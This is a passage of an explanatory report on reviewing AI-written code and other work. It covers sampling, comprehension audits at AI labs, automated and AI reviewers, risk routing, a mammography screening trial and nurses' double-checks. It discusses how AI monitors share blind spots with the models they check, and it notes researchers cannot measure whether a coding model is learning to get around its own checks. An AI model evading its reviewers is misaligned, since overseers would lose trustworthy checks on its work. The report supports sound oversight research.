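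Lawyers use a related method when software sorts a large collection of documents for a lawsuit. They read the documents that the software marks as relevant, and they estimate how many relevant ones it missed by reading a random sample of the discarded pile. If 1% of the sample is relevant and the pile holds 90,000 documents, the software missed about 900 relevant ones.

Whether missing 900 relevant documents is acceptable depends on how many the software kept. If it kept 8,100, it found 90% of the total, but if it kept 600, it found only 40%. In both cases, 1% of the discarded pile is relevant. A team that lets software approve minor changes should likewise sample the changes that no reviewer sees. It should then compare its estimate of the errors there with the errors reviewers catch elsewhere, because a low error rate across a very large number of changes can still account for most of the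 harm.

### Comprehension audits

A spot check can also examine the people responsible for the work instead of the work itself. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this for the leading AI laboratories, where AI already writes most of the code, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that staff will approve changes to future AI systems that nobody understands. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

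Each audit covers a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a new training method, which may consist of hundreds of pull requests. Contributors must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how they made their decisions. They need good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of the results. They do not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do so. Only one person in the group needs to be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

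Auditors would choose some contributions at random and others for their importance or because the records suggest people paid little attention. Only the random choices can be used to estimate how common failures are. After studying a contribution, the auditors may issue a short report instead of questioning anyone, but they can't skip one that was chosen at random.

The contributors get little notice, so that they can't learn overnight what they should have known when they approved the work. At the meeting, which might last up to ninety minutes, they may use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. Auditors follow up on vague or rehearsed answers, and give one of three grades:

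| Grade | What the auditors found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate understanding of every aspect examined | Work continues, perhaps with optional advice |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or one left by a departed colleague | A manager must close the gap by a deadline, and auditors verify it |
| Failure | A critical gap, or poor understanding of an important part | Releases that depend on the work stop until auditors verify that someone has closed the gap |

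If the contributors don't hold the meeting in time, their work stops until they do. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals should face no discipline or poor performance review, because people who expect punishment have more reason to bluff. Fagan's rule for inspections is similar, and exists for a similar reason.

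To set the number of audits, Bodkin and colleagues use the sampling formula from the start of this section, with p as the share of contributions that would fail:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of at least one failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Based on the table's figures, 17 audits a quarter would be a modest number and would almost certainly reveal a widespread loss of understanding. At a failure rate of 5%, a 99% chance of finding at least one failure would require 90 audits, which would take more than five quarters at that pace. The table also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 60%, 17 audits would give a 94% chance at a failure rate of 25%, and reaching 99% would take 29.

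Bodkin and colleagues support their claim that human attention is declining with an analysis of public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on others. Over the same period, regular contributors' code output nearly tripled, with a median rise of 183%. Multiplying these figures suggests that, roughly, comments per contributor hardly changed for work with signs of AI use and rose by about 30% for the rest. This broadly fits what happened at He and colleagues' company, where each person seemed to do a fixed amount of careful review. The analysis doesn't show whether the contributors understood their own work, so the researchers want someone to ask them.

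No laboratory has tried comprehension audits, and the paper's worked examples are fictional. The researchers propose a pilot without binding consequences, in which two outside auditors would conduct at least 22 audits over about three months. They estimate it would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting preparation such as auditor training. The two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and the pilot would count as reliable if they agreed at least 90% of the time. If they found almost no gaps in the staff's understanding, the pilot could not show whether the staff knew their work well or the questions were too easy.

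Each audit would take the invented team about 45 auditor hours, as much time as 90 ordinary reviews, so it makes sense only for work with very high stakes. An audit also does not establish that the work is right. A team can fully understand a design that contains a serious flaw, and the proposed grading rules deliberately do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures. The proposal would be useful mainly because contributors who know they may have to explain their work have a reason to read it beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

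Independent auditors are also hard to find. Few organisations have the expertise to examine a leading AI laboratory, and most of those that do depend on the laboratories for access and sometimes for income. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to letting in embedded outside evaluators, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand what they build.

### Rare disasters and clustered errors

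Spot checks are least useful for errors that are rare and very harmful. Suppose one change in 10,000 would expose customers' data. The hypothetical team submits about 25,000 changes a year, so it should expect two or three such changes. If it checks 10% of changes and detects 60% of the errors in them, it has a 6% chance of stopping any given one. Even if a year of about 2,500 checks found no such error, the rule of three, adjusted for the detection rate, would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.2%, or 50 leaks a year. To prevent such errors, the team has to examine every change that could cause one, which requires knowing where they can occur.

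Clustered errors cause a different problem, because even a large sample can contain very little information. Suppose a firm has 100 reports of 45 citations each, and one has 40 faulty citations, like KPMG's withdrawn report, while the rest have none. A checker who reads all 45 citations in one randomly chosen report has a 1% chance of picking the bad report. If she draws 45 citations at random from all the reports, she has a 33% chance of finding at least one faulty citation. Spreading the same number of checks across reports makes a cluster easier to find, although moving between reports takes more time.

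Errors in code can cluster too, since a model that gets one system's date format wrong may repeat the mistake in every change that involves those dates. A random sample will soon include the mistake if such changes are common. If they make up 1% of the work, a sample of 48 will include none of them about 62% of the time, and the team might conclude from a week without detected errors that the model is reliable. Drawing some checks from every model and every kind of task reduces this risk but leaves fewer checks for the most common work.

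Once a checker finds one error of this kind, she should read the rest of that report, or the other changes that the same model made to the same system, instead of continuing to sample at random. Errors are much more likely there than anywhere else.

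## Machine checks and sorting by risk before a person reads

Errors tend to cluster in particular tasks and parts of a system. If a team can tell where they are likely to be before anyone starts reading, it can spend its review hours there, and software can remove some of the errors first. A typical arrangement has five stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
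| Author's own check | The request and the finished change | A smaller change, with reasons and evidence | The author doesn't understand the change |
| Tests and static analysis | The code | A pass or a fail, and warnings about particular lines | Nobody wrote a test or rule for the fault |
| AI reviewer | The change and the code around it | Comments, often ranked by severity | False alarms and missed faults |
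| Risk score | Facts about the change and earlier findings | A number or a risk tier | A faulty change gets a low score |
| Routing | The risk tier | No review, light review or full review | Nobody reads the faulty change |

### The author's own check

Pre-review starts with the author, who should know what the change is for. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues ranked it among the most helpful strategies. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what an AI-written change needs before they will spend time on it. They wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond a passing test run, an author who answers questions, and someone who will maintain the code after it is merged.

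Rahman and colleagues call this reviewability and distinguish it from correctness. Reviewers can struggle with a correct change that nobody explains, and an unfinished one can be easy to review if the author says what is uncertain.

Some public projects require authors to be involved in the changes they submit. Rahman and colleagues report that Hora and Robbes found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required authors to disclose their use of AI. Such rules are hard to enforce because a reviewer sees only the description of the change, which AI can also write.

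### Tests and static analysis

The next checks are automatic. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds at Meta. Linters scan the code, without running it, for problems such as undefined variables or known security weaknesses. Build checks confirm that the code compiles and that its dependencies are available. Tests run a single function, several parts together or the whole application, and compare the result with the expected one.

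These checks are quick enough to run on every change, but they find only the faults that somebody anticipated. A linter can flag a missing bracket, but not code that applies a shop's discount after tax when it should come before. A test of the discount would catch that error. But if one AI model misread the request and wrote both the code and the test from that misreading, the test would check for the wrong price and pass.

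### Formal proofs

A formal proof covers every case its statement describes, not just the cases somebody chose to test. The author writes the statement and proof in a language that a proof checker, such as Lean, can process. The checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the steps.

Someone still has to read the statement being proved. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list and states only that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker would accept a proof that it does. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

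AI systems can already produce many such proofs for small programs. AxDafny works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and uses the checker's error messages to repair failed attempts. It succeeded on 92.7% of a Dafny benchmark, according to a blog post by Vaughan (2026). Its developers found that the proof checker and ordinary tests measured different aspects of the code, so a team would want both.

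In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI said the results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians have to follow the whole argument for those results, but for the formally proved ones they can concentrate on whether the statement and its definitions mean what they appear to mean.

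Suppose that an ordinary manuscript takes 20 hours to check, that the statement of a formally proved one takes two, and that half of the manuscripts have formal proofs. Checking all 722 would take 7,942 hours, compared with 14,440 if none had formal proofs, and 91% of that time would go to the manuscripts without formal proofs. Mathematicians would also have to judge whether each result is new and valuable, which no proof checker can do.

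### What AI reviewers find and miss

Most code has no formal statement to prove, so many firms use AI reviewers to look for the faults that tests miss. AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes one such tool. When an author opens a pull request, several AI agents search for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, the agents examine the change in the context of the whole codebase, and their findings neither approve nor block the pull request.

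A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Reviewing the invented team's 480 weekly changes this way would cost $7,200 to $12,000, about as much as its 100 hours of human review at an assumed $100 an hour.

Most published results measure how often developers accept a tool's comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three tools on 341 GitHub projects, and counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had marked it so. They also had a language model sort the comments by type, which makes it possible to calculate how many of every 100 comments were both resolved and about missing or faulty functionality:

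| Tool | Comments | Marked resolved | Resolved and about functionality, per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 13 |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 59 |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 49 |

Copilot ranks first on acceptance and last on accepted comments about functionality, because many of its comments suggested better documentation or a different way of writing the code. The last column excludes some other faults, such as logic errors, which the researchers counted separately.

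Authors can mark a comment as resolved without confirming that there was a fault, or accept a comment and forget to mark it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment, in 112 the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the comment was wrong.

Anthropic's own figures are harder to interpret. After the company adopted its tool, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The 1% figure depends on how often engineers mark bad findings. On the projects that Cynthia and colleagues studied, only 7% of unresolved comments got a reply.

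OpenAI counts code changes instead. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, its automated reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its coding agent Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. On pull requests written by people, 53% of the reviewer's comments lead to a change.

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the tool miss more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want to maximise the expected value of each finding:

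value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct finding saves an hour, checking any finding takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A finding with an 80% chance of being correct saves an average of 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes. One with a 10% chance loses an average of 8 minutes (6 − 5 − 9 = −8), so the tool should not post it. But one in ten of these withheld findings would have been correct, so a review without comments doesn't show that the code is sound.

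To count missed faults, researchers need a list of the faults that were there. OpenAI tested its reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, which leaves out any bug that neither people nor earlier tools had found. A benchmark called AACR-Bench has 1,505 comments, verified by experts, on 200 real pull requests. Using the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, a tool called OpenCodeReview scored 25.1% on it and Claude Code scored 11.6%, according to another post by Vaughan (2026). The score, known as F1, combines precision (the share of the tool's comments that match an expert comment) with recall (the share of the expert comments that the tool reproduces):

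F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A tool with 40% recall and 18% precision scores about 25%, and so does one with 18% recall and 40% precision. The score therefore doesn't show how many faults the tools missed, only that each tool either missed most of the experts' points or mixed them in with many other comments. Newer models may do better.

Studies of pull request outcomes are not very encouraging either. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compares outcomes across 3,109 pull requests and reports that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. The AI-only group may have contained weaker changes, or changes that no maintainer cared about. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* reports that, across 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions but not with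 better review quality.

Who sees the tool's output also matters. In Meta's randomised trial of AI-written fixes for reviewers' comments, reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers stopped to check the fixes. The slowdown disappeared when Maddila and colleagues showed the fixes to each change's author and collapsed them for reviewers. A team could likewise send an AI reviewer's comments first to the author, who can quickly dismiss any about deliberate choices. Many OpenAI engineers already run an AI reviewer before they submit a change.

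### When the author and the reviewer share a blind spot

OpenAI's coding agent and its reviewer use the same underlying model for different tasks. If the agent writes faulty code because it misinterpreted a request, the reviewer may make the same mistake and miss the fault.

Suppose that half of a model's errors are slips and half are misunderstandings, and that a reviewer built on the same model finds 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misunderstandings. It then finds 45% of all errors. If a second run were independent of the first, the two runs together would find 70%. But if the second run overlooks the same misunderstandings, the two find 96% of the slips and still only 10% of the misunderstandings, or 53% overall. Adding more copies of the model would hardly help. (These rates are assumptions.)

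OpenAI's data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Its reviewer caught a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that Codex's code may be harder to verify, which would also produce this pattern. They found no sign that oversight had weakened much, but they acknowledge that they cannot directly measure whether the model is learning to get around its own checks.

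A reviewer model from another company is likely to help less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% can't be used as the share of an author model's faults that a reviewer model would miss, because the models were answering benchmark questions, not reviewing code.

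People can also repeat the machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews smaller or non-randomised medical studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. A reviewer who has seen a clean AI report is therefore not a fully independent second check.

### Scoring the risk and routing the work

A risk score should reflect how likely a change is to contain an error and how much harm the error would do. It might draw on which files the change touches, how well tests cover them, how often the same AI model has failed at similar tasks, and what the AI reviewer found. The team then divides the scores into risk tiers.

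By the earlier break-even rule, a review saves an average of p × d × k hours, where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the review finds it, and k is the number of hours lost if it isn't caught. Suppose a payment change has a 1% chance of an error that would lose 1,000 hours, and a dashboard change has a 10% chance of an error that would lose 20. If reviewers find 60% of errors in both, reviewing the payment change saves an average of six hours and reviewing the dashboard change saves 1.2. Reviewers should check the payment change first, even though it is only a tenth as likely to contain an error.

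Size alone is a poor guide to risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change to one of its services that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in. A score based on length would have put that change in the lowest tier. Anthropic's tool flagged the fault, which the engineer said they would not have caught.

A change's risk tier determines whether it gets no human review, a light review or a full review. In a light review, a person might read only the lines the AI reviewer flagged, or check only that the change does what was requested. Many projects already accept AI-written changes without recorded review, whether or not anyone has assessed the risk. In popular GitHub repositories, 61% of pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review activity, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), though maintainers may have read some of them without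 leaving a comment.

### A randomised trial of sorting by machine

The best test of sorting by machine comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a system in which software determined how many radiologists would read each case. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening.

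The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score throughout. Hernström and colleagues told them to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading, and to call back any woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

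The last part of the trial followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. The results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, and The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the number of interval cancers behind the rates:

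| | Sorted by software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
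| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The drop in readings is about what the design would produce, since giving nine women in ten one reader instead of two cuts readings by 45%.

The researchers set out to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%. They succeeded: the rate with sorting was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval (0.65 to 1.18) was below 1.20. The Telegraph India described this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval also includes no change and an increase of up to 18%.

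Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have appeared in that time. Some would have surfaced later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests many were worth finding. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths or the number of harmless cancers treated.

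The trial also tested two changes at once. Removing a second reader saves time but is unlikely to help find more cancers, so the higher detection probably came from showing radiologists the marks and scores. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, MASAI supports a lighter review of low-risk cases but not skipping review altogether.

### Why the result may not carry over

Cancer looks much the same on a mammogram from one year to the next, but a software team's code, tools and AI models can change within a month. MASAI also used a scoring system that its developers had trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. A team that scores its own changes may have only a few hundred past errors to learn from, most of them made by people or by older models.

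Even within medicine, a score can fail in a new setting. Sánchez describes an external test of a sepsis model that hospitals were already using. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 63% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.63), when chance would give 50%. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* caution that MASAI covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. England has since started a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

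Follow-up in MASAI also revealed interval cancers, which showed what screening had missed, and laboratory tests confirmed each cancer. A software team may never discover an error that review missed, or may not be able to trace it to a particular change. To repeat the trial's design, the team would have to assign changes at random to sorted or unsorted review, then record for months which ones caused faults.

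### What sorting does for the invented team

The invented team's 480 weekly changes contain 24 serious errors. Let m be the share of errors that machine checks remove, and h the share of the remaining errors that lie in the 200 changes that people review. Then:

escaped errors = 24 × (1 − m) × (1 − h × d)

The table assumes that a good risk score puts 75% of the errors into the riskiest 200 changes, that machine checks remove half of all errors, and that reviewers still find 60% of the errors in what they read:

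| Policy | Errors left after machine checks | Of these, in the 200 reviewed changes | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 24 | 10 | 18 |
| Review sorted by risk | 24 | 18 | 13.2 |
| Machine checks, then random review | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Machine checks, then sorted review | 12 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Machine checks, then sorting by a misleading score | 12 | 3 | 10.2 |

In this example, machine checks help more than sorting, partly because they cover all 480 changes. The gain will be smaller if the checks remove mainly the easy errors. If reviewers then found only 40% of the remaining errors, 8.4 instead of 6.6 would escape with good sorting.

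Sorting by risk beats random review only if the 200 changes with the highest risk scores contain more than 41.7% of the errors, their share of all changes. They can contain a smaller share when, for example, a new AI model starts making mistakes in configuration files, which have always scored as low-risk. In the last row, they contain only a quarter of the errors, so the team would do better to pick changes at random.

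The team would not notice this from its usual reviews, because reviewers would find fewer errors in the high-risk tier and might conclude that quality had improved. Comparing the score with the errors they had already caught would not reveal the problem either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* shows how misleading that comparison can be. The older version of the software gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. But both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the improvement did not extend to the cancers that screening had missed.

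The remedy is to keep reading a random sample of the lowest tier. The team could divide its 100 hours like this, again with assumed numbers:

| Tier | Changes | Review hours | Errors present | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, 30 minutes each | 130 | 65 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Light review, 12.5 minutes each, finding 25% | 120 | 25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| No review, except for 20 sampled changes at 30 minutes each | 230 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |

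About 7 errors would escape each week, slightly more than the 6.6 if the team spent all its hours on the riskiest 200 changes, but sampling would help the team notice when the score stops working. Normally, the team would find an error in the sample about once every ten weeks. If 5% of the changes in the lowest tier became faulty, the team would have a 91% chance of finding at least one error in the sample within four weeks. Finding two in a month would be unusual enough to justify checking the score.

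When a sampled change is faulty, the team should work out why it scored so low. Reviewers should read the sampled changes mixed in with others and without seeing the scores, because they may look less closely at a change they know scored low.

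## Sign-off in stages: second checkers, named approvers and release gates

Once a team has sorted its changes by risk, it may want more than one person to approve the riskiest. A change to a payment system might go to a reviewer, then to the engineer who owns the system, and finally to a manager who decides when to release the change. Each controls a gate, a point the change can't pass without that person's approval.

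Organisations add these stages because a second reader may find an error that the first one missed, and because a named person will answer for the result.

### What a second look is worth

Suppose that two reviewers each find 60% of serious errors, and that the second is as likely to find an error the first missed as any other. Both then miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they find 84%. In general, two independent reviewers with a detection rate of d find:

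1 − (1 − d)²

But the invented team has only 100 review hours a week. It catches 6 errors if it reviews 200 random changes once, but only 100 × 0.05 × 0.84 = 4.2 if it reviews 100 random changes twice. The second reviewer has less to find because the first has already caught most of the errors. On average, a first look at a change catches 0.03 errors and a second catches 0.012.

A second look can be the better use of time when some changes are much riskier than others. Let the expected harm of a change be the chance that it contains a serious error, multiplied by the hours lost if that error escapes. A first look removes a share d of this harm. A second look removes a share d of what is left, which is (1 − d) × d of the original. Looking at change A again therefore does more good than looking at change B for the first time when:

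harm of A × (1 − d) × d > harm of B × d

Dividing both sides by d and rearranging gives:

harm of A / harm of B > 1 / (1 − d)

At a detection rate of 60%, a second review of A saves more than a first review of B only if A's expected harm is more than 2.5 times B's. In the earlier example, the payment change has an expected harm of 10 hours (1% of 1,000) and the dashboard change has 2 hours (10% of 20), a ratio of 5. The team should review the payment change twice before reviewing the dashboard change, because the second payment review saves 2.4 hours on average and the first dashboard review saves 1.2. A third payment review would save only 0.96 hours, so the dashboard change should come next.

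The required ratio rises with the reviewers' detection rate, from 1.4 at 30% to 10 at 90%, when there is little left for a second person to find.

All of this assumes independence. If a pair finds a share D of the errors between them, adding the second reviewer removes D − d of the harm, and the required ratio becomes d / (D − d). The table shows some assumed cases:

| How the pair works | First reviewer finds | Second finds, of what is left | Together | Required ratio of harms |
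|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 60% | 84% | 2.5 |
| Both struggle with the same errors | 60% | 30% | 72% | 5 |
| The second mostly trusts the first | 60% | 10% | 64% | 15 |
| Each relies on the other | 37% | 37% | 60% | No ratio is high enough |

In the last case, two people do the work of one and take twice as long.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it. In an independent double-check, each nurse works through the order, the drug and the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other what to expect. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe, says it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it.

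*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) describes a simulation in which 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a patient with sepsis. The researchers planted drug errors and required only some of the pairs to double-check. All the pairs that double-checked noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the others, but only 33% noticed a wrong dose, against 9% of the others. Anyone who reads the label can spot a wrong vial. Finding a wrong dose takes a calculation based on the patient's weight, so a second nurse who also skips the calculation won't catch the error.

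A newer simulation trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals work both ways, in random order. The last column below gives the share that two nurses would have found if each had done as well as a nurse working alone and their misses had been independent:

| Share of planted errors found | Single check | Independent double-check | Two independent single checks, calculated |
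|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Nurses with under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The second nurse helped, but only about half as much as independence would predict. With these rates, a second check does more good than a first check elsewhere only if the dose carries about 5.8 times the expected harm, instead of 3 times. (This assumes that the two checks take equally long. In the trial, double-checking added about five minutes to each set of medications.)

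The whole gain came from experienced nurses. Among early-career nurses, the fall from 73% to 67% was not statistically significant, but they clearly tried less hard in pairs, finding 26% more errors when checking alone than when making the first of two checks. The trial suggests that an inexperienced first checker may leave the work to the second, which matters because inexperienced people's work is where a second check would seem most useful.

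Nurses in both simulations knew that researchers were testing them. On real wards, double-checks look quite different. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney, where the policy required independent double-checks for most drugs and explained them with a flow chart. For 3,563 doses that needed one, the nurses made an independent check 36 times, or 1%. For 92.5% of the doses, one nurse primed the other. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses with a missing or incomplete check. (The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, which is why the numbers are so high.)

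After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the researchers found no significant benefit, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher. Hardly anyone carried out the procedure as written, and each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 nursing hours a day across the hospital.

The same nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Less experienced nurses asked for these checks more often, so nurses may ask when they are unsure, which is when help is most useful. Because the nurses chose which doses to check, those doses may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Still, the result is a reason to let reviewers call in a colleague whenever they want, not only when a rule requires it.

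Double-checks seem to work least well in an emergency. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when two nurses double-checked the drug, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't notice the mistake.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. In one randomised trial with real patients, however, errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medications with double-checking. Much of the uncertainty comes from what hospitals record. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, point out that studies often count a check as done because someone documented it, whether or not the second nurse thought independently.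 The nurses in the studies they reviewed skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads or the lack of a second nurse, and those conditions also make the remaining checks superficial.

### Choosing a different kind of second check

ISMP still recommends independent double-checks, but only at the few points where an error would do the most harm. It also distinguishes a person's own slips, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as mixing up two drugs with similar labels. A second nurse will seldom repeat the first nurse's miscalculation, but similar labels can mislead them both.

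Many errors in AI output come from the context the model was given. An ambiguous request, for example, can mislead the model, then the author, then every reviewer who reads it. A second reviewer is more likely to notice the misunderstanding if she asks the requester what they wanted before she reads the code or the first reviewer's comments.

It also helps to tell the second checker what to look for. ISMP describes an experiment in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for errors, including drugs intended for a different patient. Nurses detected 80% of these mix-ups when the checklist told them to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it didn't. Similarly, one code reviewer could compare the change with the request while another traces what happens to private data. They would duplicate less of each other's work, though only one of them would look carefully for each kind of fault.

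A team can also add a gate that needs very little reading by releasing each change to, say, 5% of users for a day before everyone else gets it. If half of all serious errors show up in that day and the team undoes those changes, serious errors do 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 100% = 52.5% of the harm they would otherwise do. Real use exposes faults that reviewers all miss, so this gate is much more independent of the earlier reviews than another reader would be. It doesn't protect against errors that nobody can undo, such as a leak of customer data, or errors that take months to appear.

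### Slack behind a reliable partner

Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had people watch for failures of an automated system. Those who shared the job and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the combined findings of both partners were no better than one person's. People who shared the job but expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as people working alone, and a pair of them did better than one person.

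A 25% drop in effort doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a second person. If each reviewer on the invented team found 45% of errors instead of 60%, two working independently would still find about 70%. Cymek's pairs did no better than people working alone, so the two partners probably also missed many of the same failures, unless people working alone already found almost all of them.

A later experiment replaced the partner with a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. In a setup resembling AI-assisted review, one group received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects, and looked for any it had missed. The robot missed nothing on the first 240 boards and five defects on the last 80. These students found an average of 3.3 of the five, while students who had worked alone found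 4.2.

The two groups spent about the same time on each board, looked at about the same share of it, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those who checked after the robot were looking without taking in what they saw. If so, an organisation can't detect the problem from how long a reviewer had a file open or how far she scrolled.

The evidence is thin, however. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The design also can't separate reliance on a partner from the effect of rare targets, because students working alone came across defects on about a quarter of the boards, while those working after the robot went through 240 boards with no defects left to find. *Idle Minds* reports other experiments with AI partners, in which the effect on people's effort varied.

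A good first checker creates both problems, because she gives the next person a reason to relax and leaves very little to find. A manager who signs whatever two competent engineers have approved is in the same position as that next person. Individual feedback should help with loafing, and planted errors would provide that feedback while making faults less rare. For this to work, the team has to record what each reviewer found before the reviewers see each other's comments.

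### Whether being answerable makes people check

If feedback makes people more careful, a signature might too, because the signer expects to answer for mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability on students who ran a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid failed to report and followed its bad advice less often. Holding students accountable for other parts of the task did not have the same effect.

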